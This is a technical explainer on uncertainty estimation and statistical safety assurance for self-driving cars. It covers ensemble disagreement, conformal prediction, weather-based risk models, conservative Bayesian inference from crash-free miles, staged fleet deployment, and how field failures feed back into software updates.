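Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. It is the sum of the average entropy of the individual predictions, which researchers usually read as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the models, which they usually read as epistemic. The disagreement is also how much someone could expect to learn about the answer by finding out which model was right.

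Take four models that each give a probability that the shape at the roadside is a pedestrian and not a road sign:

| Outputs of the four models | Total (bits) | Average (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged prediction. As in active learning, more training data would probably help only with the second, where at least two of the models have learned something wrong.

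When the outputs are 0.7 and 0.3, the models are again split two against two, but the formula gives a disagreement of only 0.12 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as a known flaw, in which vague but different predictions are counted as noise in the data. Comparing the models pair by pair captures more of the difference, but one common version of that measure can become extremely large when a model gives a probability close to zero.

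### Do the estimates measure ignorance?

Disagreement between models can reveal only the errors they do not share. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates this with artificial data generated from a known curve. On one side of the graph, the curve wiggles sharply and the data contain almost no noise, but all the networks in the ensemble fit a smoother curve. Because they make much the same mistake, their disagreement stays low, and their errors show up as higher noise estimates instead.

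A network that estimates the noise in its data learns roughly the true noise variance plus the square of its own systematic error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the network's predictions are off by 0.5, it will estimate a variance of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. About 96 percent of this apparent noise comes from missing knowledge, and a better model could remove it.

An ensemble also misses the uncertainty that comes from which training data happened to be sampled, because all its members train on the same set. To measure this effect, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets and trained 10 networks on each. Predictions varied more across these 200 networks than an ordinary ensemble of 10 indicated. The other methods they tried also gave estimates that were too low. They advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for systematic error separately, with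 held-out data or expert knowledge.

Manchingal and colleagues argue, more basically, that a single probability distribution cannot express ignorance, because it must divide all belief among the possible answers even when there is no evidence. They prefer sets of distributions, which can give a range, such as a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 that a pedestrian is present. In their comparison, models of this kind do better at recognising unfamiliar pictures. But they develop such models themselves, and Gillis and Trappenberg find little independent testing of one prominent example. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes checking whether epistemic estimates are calibrated, which would at least give the rival methods a common test.

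The criticism of the name seems right, but it is less of an argument against using ensembles. An ensemble that misses part of the epistemic uncertainty can still give useful warnings, as long as nobody treats a low estimate as proof that little of this uncertainty remains.

### Prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90 percent, but it doesn't explain why an answer is uncertain. Developers take 99 labelled pictures that the model has not trained on and score how badly it did on each, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave the correct class. They sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as a limit. In operation, the set includes every class with a score at or below that limit.

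If a new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the first 90 with a probability of at least 90 percent. In general, with *n* calibration scores and a permitted miss rate *α*, the limit is the score with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model produces large sets.

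If the limit is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. For a shape with a probability of 0.55 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "road sign", the set contains both, and the braking system has to allow for a pedestrian.

The guarantee is an average over all pictures. If one picture in ten shows rain, a system can reach 90 percent by covering 98 percent of the dry scenes and 18 percent of the rainy ones. The guarantee also fails if the mix of conditions changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports a test that mixed 26 domains in varying proportions. The standard method fell short of its target in some mixtures. Three adaptive versions and a method designed for the worst case met the target in all of them, but the worst-case method covered many more cases than intended.

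Developers who know what has changed can give more weight to calibration scores from similar conditions, or to recent ones if conditions drift slowly, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. A running system seldom has that knowledge, but it can adjust to its own misses. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses a rule called adaptive conformal inference for this:

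*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *λ*(*α* − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and *λ* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.02, a miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.018, which makes the next set larger. Each hit raises it by 0.002, so nine hits cancel one miss.

This rule works without any assumption about where the data come from. If *α*ₜ falls below 0, the set includes everything and cannot miss, which pushes *α*ₜ back up. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss, which pushes it down. Since *α*ₜ can never wander far, adding up the adjustments over *T* predictions shows that the observed miss rate differs from 0.1 by at most

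(0.9 + *λ*) / (*λT*).

With *λ* = 0.02, that is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.46 after 10,000.

*Green SARC* (2026), a paper on limiting the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, tests the same rule on a system that was calibrated on short conversations and then run on long ones. A fixed limit covered 98.8 percent of cases instead of the intended 90, so it was too cautious and rejected work needlessly. The adaptive version, also with a step size of 0.02, returned to 90.0 percent. A shift in the other direction would make a fixed limit too permissive, which would be dangerous in a car.

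The misses could all fall in the first hour of fog without changing the long-run average. The rule also needs the right answer after every prediction. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in half a second gets that answer half a second later, but only if it has detected the pedestrian. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own answers in place of missing labels. With a correction for the model's uncertainty, this reduced the loss of coverage in the paper's image tests but made the prediction sets larger.

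Acting on the sets can also change the behavior they predict. If a car keeps a wider distance because its margin has grown, the cars around it may behave differently, and the old scores would then no longer describe the traffic. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating the margins can therefore invalidate the guarantee, and adds an allowance for the change.

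### Taking the weather into account

Operating conditions can also be a reason to distrust a car's detector, whatever it outputs for a particular image. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* applies this idea to a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. Engineers start from the hazard, a failure to detect someone, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. They represent these causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, and add the completeness of the training data and the spread of predictions from Monte Carlo dropout.

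Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulated drives can refine. When the car's sensors register rain, the network recalculates the probability that the detector is working properly. The developers ran this in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a script to change the weather mid-drive. They don't report how many failures the score would have caught, so the test shows that the calculation can run during a drive but shows little about how useful the score is as a warning.

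Some of the published rules for the limits of the ODD, which the software learned from simulated drives, also look unreliable. Under the same restrictions on light, fog and sun, one rule puts the car outside its ODD above about 44 km/h, but another puts it back inside above about 57 km/h if the rain is below a certain intensity.

CUBICS, the method that divides the ODD into situations, replaces expert judgement with counts. Herd and colleagues tested it on a current object detector, using the 10,000 validation pictures of BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people overall, or 65 percent. It also found 65 percent in clear daylight, but 58 percent on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

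With a uniform prior, the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is 25 percent, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the 22 people were in unrelated scenes, there is about a 0.5 percent chance that the true rate exceeds one half. So a small sample can show that the detector is poor in these conditions, though not exactly how poor. When Herd and colleagues recombined all the situations, the average stayed at 65 percent, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times as high as for the pooled count because it included the doubt about rare situations.

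A car could look up its current situation in such a table and slow down in fog, but it would first have to recognise the fog. In the test, the weather labels came with the pictures. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the fog category, even a small share of them visibly raised the estimate.

### When the output is text

Language models need a different measure because many sentences can express the same answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called semantic entropy. The model answers the same question several times, a second model groups the answers that imply each other, and the software calculates the entropy over the groups. If five of ten answers mean that a valve is open and the other five mean that it is closed, the entropy is 1 bit, however much the wording varies. If all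 ten mean that it is open, the entropy is 0, even if the valve is actually closed.

Semantic entropy needs ten runs and a second model for a single answer. Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares methods of both kinds on several tasks, including HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On one of its evaluation measures, semantic entropy scored 50.1 and the model's stated probability scored 49.9, each with a margin of nearly 5 points, so the extra runs made no detectable difference there. Two variants of another method, which uses the model's written reasoning, scored 39.7 and 62.8, so the details of a method can evidently matter more than its general type.

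Answers may also vary because the question is vague. A model asked for the dose of a medicine might sometimes give the adult dose and sometimes the children's dose. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes clarifying the question first, then attributing any remaining variation to epistemic uncertainty. However, Gillis and Trappenberg caution that most current uncertainty scores for language models are heuristics that are not guaranteed to keep working when the model, prompt or subject changes.

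### From a warning to the brakes

These numbers can protect people only once a designer has decided what the car should do when they rise. Aravantinos and Schlicht borrow a procedure for this from hardware safety. Engineers list the faults that matter, such as missing a pedestrian or mistaking a car for one, set an alarm threshold for each, and choose a reaction. Then they measure the share of faults that trigger the alarm, called diagnostic coverage. If a detector misses 200 pedestrians in a test and the alarm goes off for 150 of them, the coverage is 75 percent.

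This avoids much of the argument about what the estimators measure, since an alarm can be useful whatever its number means. But the result applies only to the faults in the test set. Lowering the threshold raises both coverage and the number of false alarms. At ten pictures a second, an alarm that goes off for 1 percent of harmless pictures would sound every ten seconds on average.

For the shape at dusk, the mildest reaction is to slow down. Dropping from 60 to 40 km/h cuts the stopping distance on a dry road from about 20 metres to about 9, and the camera can take more pictures before the car reaches the shape. Slowing down also carries a risk if another car is close behind.

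The car can also look again with another sensor. Suppose that the camera leaves the probability of a pedestrian at 0.5, and that an infrared sensor responds to 90 percent of pedestrians and 5 percent of road signs. If it responds, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.10. On average, the second look removes about 0.62 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. It helps even if all the camera models agree on 0.5, a case that the entropy formula treats as purely aleatoric. A second picture from the same camera might add almost no information.

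A system sometimes has to move to learn. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off course because of a loose wheel. The robot can't tell from the drift alone whether its position estimate is wrong or its wheels are faulty, but a few deliberate test movements could distinguish the two. In one of the paper's simulations, a walking robot lost 19 percent of its performance when some sensor readings were missing and 27 percent when its dynamics changed. It lost 77 percent when both happened together, far more than the 46 percent sum of the separate losses. But only about 13 percent of the 120 configurations had a combined loss that exceeded the sum by more than 5 percent of normal performance.

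To decide when to start probing, Banerjee and Goan add the robot's uncertainty about its state to its uncertainty about its dynamics. The sum is meant to indicate how closely the two are linked, but it will also be high if both are large and unrelated. They also use the share of missing sensor readings, a figure that a robot with an unnoticed sensor fault wouldn't have. Cars have less freedom to experiment than a slow robot. Braking lightly on an empty road could reveal how slippery it is, but a test swerve beside a pedestrian would be reckless.

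If the doubt remains, the car can hand over to a fallback, provided the fallback still has time to act. The car can also record the event for developers to use in retraining.

### Confident and wrong

All these reactions depend on a signal crossing a threshold, which may not happen even when the system is wrong. For example, a pedestrian might carry a large reflective board past the car on a clear evening. If the training pictures contained nothing similar, all four models may have learned that a bright, flat surface at the roadside is a sign, and each gives a probability of 0.01 for "pedestrian". Their entropy is 0.08 bits and their disagreement is zero. The features lie close to those of real signs, so a distance-based detector does not flag them. The conformal set contains only "road sign". The weather is good, so a warning based on conditions is not triggered either.

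The car therefore doesn't slow down, look again or switch to the fallback. It doesn't record the event either, so the developers may never hear of it unless there is an accident or another sensor contradicts the camera.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced an error of this kind in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537 at separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented both in much the same way. In tests with larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage that no deployed detector has, but it still could not separate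 the hardest sets cleanly.

They conclude that ensembles, larger models and training on sample outliers do not solve the underlying problem, because a model's doubt about which known class to choose is different from the novelty of the input. A model with only three classes is an extreme case, and the same kinds of detector often do well on pictures that look very different from the training data. Unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones, including people on the road, remain hard to detect.

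A second sensor helps only if it has enough influence on the result. If the earlier calculation uses the camera's 0.01 instead of 0.5, a response from the infrared sensor raises the probability of a pedestrian to only 15 percent. One remedy is to let a separate obstacle check trigger the brakes regardless of the classifier's output. The self-parking car's published design has no such check. Its emergency brake acts only when the object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance, so it will not act for a pedestrian the detector misses.

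## How are test results and operating experience combined into one safety claim?

A car with such a blind spot may drive for months before anyone carries a reflective board past it. Until then its record is clean, and its developers have to decide how much that record adds to what they concluded before release. They can combine the two with Bayes' rule. Their prior is their confidence on the day of release, based on the offline evidence, and they update it as the car operates without failures. The calculation is simplest if neither the car nor its operating conditions change, because past driving is then fully relevant to future driving.

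### A car that is either safe or unsafe

Suppose that a car is either safe, with an average of one crash per 10 million miles, or unsafe, with one per 100,000 miles. Tests, simulation and analysis have left the developers 90 percent sure that it is safe. If crashes occur independently, Bayes' rule gives

P(safe | *n* crash-free miles) = 0.9 e^(−*n*/10,000,000) / (0.9 e^(−*n*/10,000,000) + 0.1 e^(−*n*/100,000)).

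A safe car has a 99 percent chance of driving its first 100,000 miles without a crash, and an unsafe car has a 37 percent chance. If a car drives that far without a crash, confidence that it is safe rises from 0.9 to about 0.960. After 500,000 crash-free miles, confidence reaches 0.9992, because an unsafe car has less than a 1 percent chance of driving that far without a crash.

Somebody has to drive those miles first. On the day of release, the probability of at least one crash in the first 100,000 miles is

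0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.632 ≈ 0.072,

or about 7 percent. Seven-eighths of this risk comes from the possibility that the car is unsafe. After 100,000 clean miles, the probability of a crash in the next 100,000 is 3.5 percent, and after 500,000 it is 1.0 percent. Nearly all of that last figure is aleatoric, since it comes from the safe car's own crash rate.

An unsafe car crashes 100 times as often as a safe one, so a single crash divides the odds that the car is safe by 100. If the crash happens at the end of the first 100,000 miles, confidence that the car is safe drops to about 20 percent. The car must then drive about 465,000 miles without a crash to bring confidence back to its level just before the crash.

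The figure of 0.9992 depends on the crash rate assumed for an unsafe car. Suppose instead that an unsafe car crashes once per million miles. It then has a 61 percent chance of completing 500,000 miles without a crash, so a clean record is only weak evidence against it, and confidence that the car is safe reaches only 0.934. The prior confidence was 0.9 in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the crash rate assumed for the other 10 percent, and developers seldom have evidence about that rate.

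### The most pessimistic prior

A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible range of crash rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that assessors can rarely justify one. People often choose a function because it seems plausible or simplifies the mathematics, which adds assumptions they have no evidence for. These assumptions can determine the answer when there are few or no failures to count, though data with many failures would outweigh them.

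Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks assessors only for the beliefs they can defend. Zhao and colleagues use two in their main example. Let *X* be the unknown probability of a fatality per mile. The first belief is that the car meets its developers' engineering goal *ε* with probability *θ*:

P(*X* ≤ *ε*) = *θ*.

The second is that *X* has a lower bound, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre fail on a motorway.

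Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs. CBI uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim that *X* is at most *p*, where *p* is a less demanding limit than *ε*. If the record has no fatalities, this prior puts all of the share *θ* at *ε*, the point between the floor and *ε* where a clean record is least likely. The remaining 1 − *θ* covers cars that miss the goal. Some of them might still satisfy the claim, but the assessor has no evidence for that, so the prior puts them all just above *p*, where they violate the claim by the smallest margin and so have the best chance of a clean record.

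The result is

confidence after *n* clean miles = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / (*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

This is the two-car calculation again, except that the method now chooses the unsafe car. For very small rates, the distance needed for 95 percent confidence is approximately

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*).

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a car is at least as safe as American drivers were in 2013. The engineering goal is a fatality rate 100 times lower than theirs. If prior confidence that the car meets this goal is 90 percent, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough to support the claim. At 50 percent the car needs 273 million, and at 10 percent it needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. In this example, offline evidence that raises prior confidence from 50 to 90 percent reduces the driving needed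 by about 200 million miles.

Looser requirements make the distances practical. For a vehicle in a restricted area, with a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles, a goal of one in 10,000 and the same 90 percent confidence, the distance falls from about 3,000 miles to about 830.

The method never supports a claim stricter than *ε*, however far the car drives, because the stated beliefs allow every good car to lie exactly at *ε*. It also depends on a defensible value for *θ*. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as intended. Developers could then raise this estimate if the new system runs in simulation without failing. Past failures are a reason to keep the estimate modest. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that the early Space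 Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. Engineers had spent heavily on developing and verifying both systems.

A fatality changes which prior is worst. It may now be the one that assumes a good car is almost perfect, because such a car would hardly ever have had the accident. For a claim of at most one death per 243 million miles, with one death on record and *θ* still at 90 percent, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the car must drive 3.9 billion miles. A uniform prior would require 1.15 billion. The floor of 10⁻¹⁵, which doesn't affect the result for a clean record, now greatly affects the required distance.

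The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers software that acts only on demand, as an emergency brake does. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99 percent confidence that the software will handle the next 46 correctly. The paper then keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that agrees with these probabilities requires 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many.

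This prior puts almost all the belief at a failure rate of about one in 4,200 demands. The uniform prior spreads the same belief evenly over rates up to 100 percent, and at most of those rates the software would fail a test almost at once. An assessor who chooses the uniform prior for convenience therefore assumes, without evidence, that bad software is easy to catch, even though the prior looks neutral.

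No single prior is worst for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues warn that someone who uses the worst prior for one claim to support a different claim will be too optimistic.

### Letting a fleet grow

Developers who cannot show that a system will be safe over its whole lifetime may still be able to support a claim that it will be safe for the next few months. Bishop and colleagues use this to plan a staged deployment, which they call "bootstrapping". A small fleet first operates for a limited time. If it operates safely, developers have more confidence to extend its operation, and they repeat this as the safety record grows.

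The simplest version needs only one prior belief, the probability *P*₀ that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. A mishap can be any event that the assessor wants to rule out, such as a fatal accident or a violation of the safety envelope. Suppose that the fleet has completed *T* miles without one and the plan is to drive another *kT*. If the system does have a fault, let *x* be the probability that it would complete the first *T* miles without a mishap. It would complete all (*k* + 1)*T* miles with probability *x*^(*k*+1), so

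P(no mishap in the next *kT* miles) = (*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀)*x*^(*k*+1)) / (*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀)*x*).

The guaranteed confidence is the smallest value of this expression over all *x* between 0 and 1. It depends only on *P*₀ and *k*, so the distance *T* matters only relative to the planned distance.

With *P*₀ = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the guarantee is 94 percent. The worst case for this guarantee is a fault that causes a mishap about once in 2.7*T* miles. Such a fault had a 69 percent chance of causing no mishap so far and has an 84 percent chance of causing one in the next 5*T* miles. Milder faults are less likely to cause a mishap over that distance, and more severe ones would probably have caused one already.

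Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior confidence *P*₀ needed for several targets:

| Future miles for each past mile (*k*) | For 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Suppose that, before the driving starts, an assessor is only 50 percent sure that the system is free of faults. Once the system has driven some distance without failure, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it will drive another one-fifth of that distance without failure. To be 95 percent confident about a further distance a hundred times as long as the one already driven, the assessor must be almost 95 percent sure before the driving starts that the system is free of faults.

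Bishop and colleagues call the period that the record supports the "confidence horizon". For a fixed fleet with *k* = 5, two clean months support another ten. A growing fleet uses up the same miles sooner. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of the time *t*, so the horizon *h* satisfies (*t* + *h*)² = (*k* + 1)*t*², which gives

*h* = (√(*k* + 1) − 1) *t*.

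With *k* = 5, one clean year then supports only 1.45 more years.

In one example, five industrial vehicles operate for two years without a mishap, which gives 120 vehicle-months of experience and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years at that fleet size. If the company then adds ten vehicles every month, the horizon shrinks to about ten months. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never drops below about 15 months. A company or regulator can therefore choose a rate of expansion that leaves enough time to review the evidence.

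The guarantee holds only if the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same, and if past trips are representative of future ones. A single test car, for example, cannot cover all the regions where a future fleet will operate.

The fleet also has to have no mishaps. A single mishap proves that the system has a fault, and because the assessor has stated no belief about how often faulty systems fail, the worst case is a system that fails almost every time. The guaranteed confidence therefore drops to zero. Salako and Muhammad explain that an assessor can avoid this drop only with evidence that the failure rate is very low but not zero. Bishop and colleagues consider the drop reasonable early in operation. A car that averages one serious accident per 100 million kilometres would have only a 0.1 percent chance of having one in its first 100,000 kilometres, so an accident that early would be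 a strong warning.

Bishop and colleagues find it plausible that the software in simple safety subsystems, in places such as factories and mines, has no faults. Hardly anyone would believe this of a self-driving car for public roads, so there they replace "no faults" with a very low accident rate. This works only while the planned distance is too short for that rate to add much risk.

The example starts with 80 percent confidence that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. The assessor demands 90 percent confidence in mishap-free operation, which allows three times as many further vehicle-months as the cars have already driven (*k* = 3). After one test car has driven for a month without a mishap, three cars may drive the next month. If the fleet later levels off at nine cars with 13 vehicle-months completed, it may drive another 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months for the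 whole fleet. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the approximation is good for about the first million kilometres.

However, the scheme cannot justify the first month of operation. With no past miles, the horizon is zero, so the safety claim for that month relies entirely on the prior. In the worst case compatible with 80 percent confidence, the chance of a mishap that month is about 20 percent, twice what the assessor accepts afterwards.

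### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that such schemes expose other road users to undue risk. His talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) criticized bootstrapping from mishap-free testing, including arguments that a system is "probably perfect". It also covered phased deployments, in which a company releases an update to a few vehicles first. Koopman proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead of the miles driven.

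A calculation with the theorem gives the objection some force. Suppose that *P*₀ is 0.92 and a fleet has driven 200,000 miles without a death. The theorem then gives 95 percent confidence that the next million miles will also pass without a death, which leaves up to a 5 percent chance of a fatal accident. For human drivers at the 2013 American rate, the chance over the same distance would be about 1 percent. The worst fault in this calculation causes a death about every 540,000 miles, roughly 170 times the human rate, yet it had a 69 percent chance of causing no deaths in the first 200,000 miles. Nearly all the protection against such a fault therefore comes from the value chosen for *P*₀, which is a matter of judgement.

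In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe a circular dependency in which only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Testing alone won't resolve this, because it misses too many rare events. They imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90 percent chance of being absent from the road tests.

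They would therefore allow deployment when there is a reasonable expectation of safety, even if the uncertainty is still large. That expectation has to be based on as much testing as is practical, rigorous engineering, and a strong safety culture at the company. The company also has to commit to reducing the uncertainty with data from operation, by linking measurements to the claims in the safety case and investigating near misses without waiting for crashes.

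Near misses can help a great deal because they are more common than crashes. Suppose that the safe and the unsafe car from the first example both have 50 near misses for every crash. Then 10,000 miles without a near miss raise confidence to 0.9992, the same as 500,000 miles without a crash. The chance of a crash during those miles is about 1 percent instead of 14 percent. This advantage depends on the ratio of near misses to crashes, which nobody knows for a new car. The advantage could disappear for the faults that matter most, since a car that doesn't recognise a pedestrian may hit the first one it meets.

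The two sides disagree less than the talk suggests. Koopman and Wagner accept small pilot deployments if the developer expects the car to be safe enough at that scale. Bishop and colleagues present their calculation as a contribution to the kind of safety argument Koopman advocates, and they have to take their prior from the evidence in such an argument. Waymo (2025) describes how the company combines the two approaches in practice. It bases its judgment of readiness on a prediction made before deployment, then checks that prediction against data from the road.

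The conditions that Bishop and colleagues attach to their theorem address part of the objection. A company that follows them must state the acceptable risk in advance, keep the expansion within it and stop relying on the record after a mishap. The conditions do not establish who may accept a risk on behalf of pedestrians and other drivers, or how to show that a prior of 0.92 is not too optimistic.

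In a message to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) agrees with Koopman that the assumption of an unchanging car on unchanging roads is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under these ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. He adds that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence people can have before it. In the same discussion, Chambers (2025) argues that any change to the software invalidates the record, and quotes another message in which Strigini mentions an ethical question about moving risk between current and future users. If early deployment makes later cars safer, current road users bear the risk and later ones get most of the benefit. People can use a probability calculation to estimate how large that risk might be, but not to decide whether the exchange is fair.

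### Records that leave out the kind of failure

Any use of field data also depends on what the records contain. A safety monitor that can trigger the brakes may fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by missing a real hazard. A coarse record counts failures without distinguishing between the two.

Recording the type of failure as well as the number can greatly change a safety claim, as an invented example shows. Suppose a monitor is either good or bad. A good one fails once in 10,000 decisions, and one in a thousand of its failures is a missed hazard. A bad one fails once in 1,000 decisions, and half of its failures are missed hazards. The developers are 90 percent sure that their monitor is good, and the record shows one failure in 5,000 decisions. A good monitor is about nine times as likely as a bad one to produce exactly one failure, so their confidence rises to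 98.8 percent. If the record had also shown that the failure was a missed hazard, their confidence would have fallen to 14 percent.

CBI does not protect against this if the assessor applies it to the total count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares coarse and detailed records of a monitor like this one. The assessor is 90 percent sure in advance that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and wants 95 percent confidence in a limit on that probability. Until a failure occurs, both kinds of record give the same result because there is nothing to classify.

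The coarse and detailed records start to give different results after the first failure. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. With the coarse record, about 9 billion further decisions without a failure would restore the lost confidence. With the detailed record, it would take about 10 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. These targets are only illustrative, but the reason for the gap is general. A good monitor might be almost incapable of the kind of failure that occurred, with nearly all of its small failure probability in the other kind. The failure is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good, and someone who sees only the total cannot account for this.

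In this comparison, the assessor assumes that each kind of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. Without such a minimum, one kind of failure might be impossible for a good monitor, and a single failure of that kind would reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, which no amount of later success could restore.

Salako and Muhammad also give a method for records that are already incomplete. For example, two failures whose types weren't recorded could be two false alarms, two missed hazards or one of each. The assessor works out the guaranteed confidence for every possible combination and uses the lowest result. This keeps the claim conservative, though the lowest result may be zero.

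Recording the kind of failure from the start is better but can be difficult. If a car brakes hard and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out, analysts must use data from before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it. This reconstruction relies on a model of how the car and other road users would have moved. Salako and Muhammad do not account for errors in these judgements in their calculations.

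They do examine what happens when the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent. In their example, which has no failures, confidence rises at first as the clean record grows, but eventually falls and approaches zero. A monitor with a high overall failure rate can run for a very long time without failing if it stays in easy conditions. Once the assessor allows for this, an extremely long clean record may fit such a monitor better than a reliable one. To tell the two apart, the assessor needs to know where and in what conditions the cars drove, as well as how far.

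## How does field experience get back into the system through updates?

To correct a failure, developers also need to know where and under what conditions it happened. They usually deliver the correction as a field update, which goes through a cycle of several steps.

### From an incident to a new version

Developers first choose what to record, because a fleet produces far more sensor data than anyone could label. A car might save the seconds around hard braking, a disagreement between sensors or a request for remote help. Salako and Muhammad describe a fuller log that would record every decision a safety monitor makes, along with the software version, the sensor data behind the decision and the operating conditions. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which concerns school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo how the company had learned of each incident and how often each car had encountered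 a stopped bus. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of encounters as well as the number of failures.

Next, analysts have to establish what the car should have done, using a rule that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the software's own output. If they relied on the detector, they would count every pedestrian it missed as an empty road. In a large American trial of warning systems for connected cars, which Salako and Muhammad cite as a precedent, the cars recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts later used the recordings to separate valid alerts from false and missed ones.

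Then the developers look for the cause. A car may fail to brake for a pedestrian at dusk because the training data contained few such scenes, because the lens was dirty, or because the planning software gave something else priority. More pictures of pedestrians at dusk would help with the first problem but not the last. Depending on the cause, the developers retrain a network, rewrite a rule or exclude the situation from the ODD.

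The new version has to handle the recorded failures and still do what the old version did well, since retraining can change a network's answers on any input. Developers should keep some of the failures out of the training data and use them to test the new version. A network will usually get a picture right if it has trained on it, so testing on that picture reveals little about how the network will handle new ones.

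The last step is a staged release, in which a few vehicles or users receive the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares the two over the same weeks. It helps to decide beforehand which results would stop the rollout, and to keep the old version ready. A small first stage mainly reveals frequent problems. If the whole fleet would produce a failure once a week, a tenth of the fleet will produce it about once every ten weeks, and few companies wait that long before widening a release.

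*Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) pairs this slow cycle with a fast one. When a running system detects that it may be in an unknown hazardous condition, it reacts immediately, and the detection also starts the redesign.

### Errors in the data

A system that records only the failures it detects will leave out the rest. Suppose a fleet misses 100 pedestrians in a year, and a second sensor catches 40 of these misses and triggers a recording. The developers retrain on the recordings, and the next year the fleet records only four misses. This looks like a 90 percent improvement, but if the other 60 misses had different causes, the true total has fallen only from 100 to 64. A random sample of ordinary driving would give a less biased estimate, but it would have to be very large to contain many rare failures.

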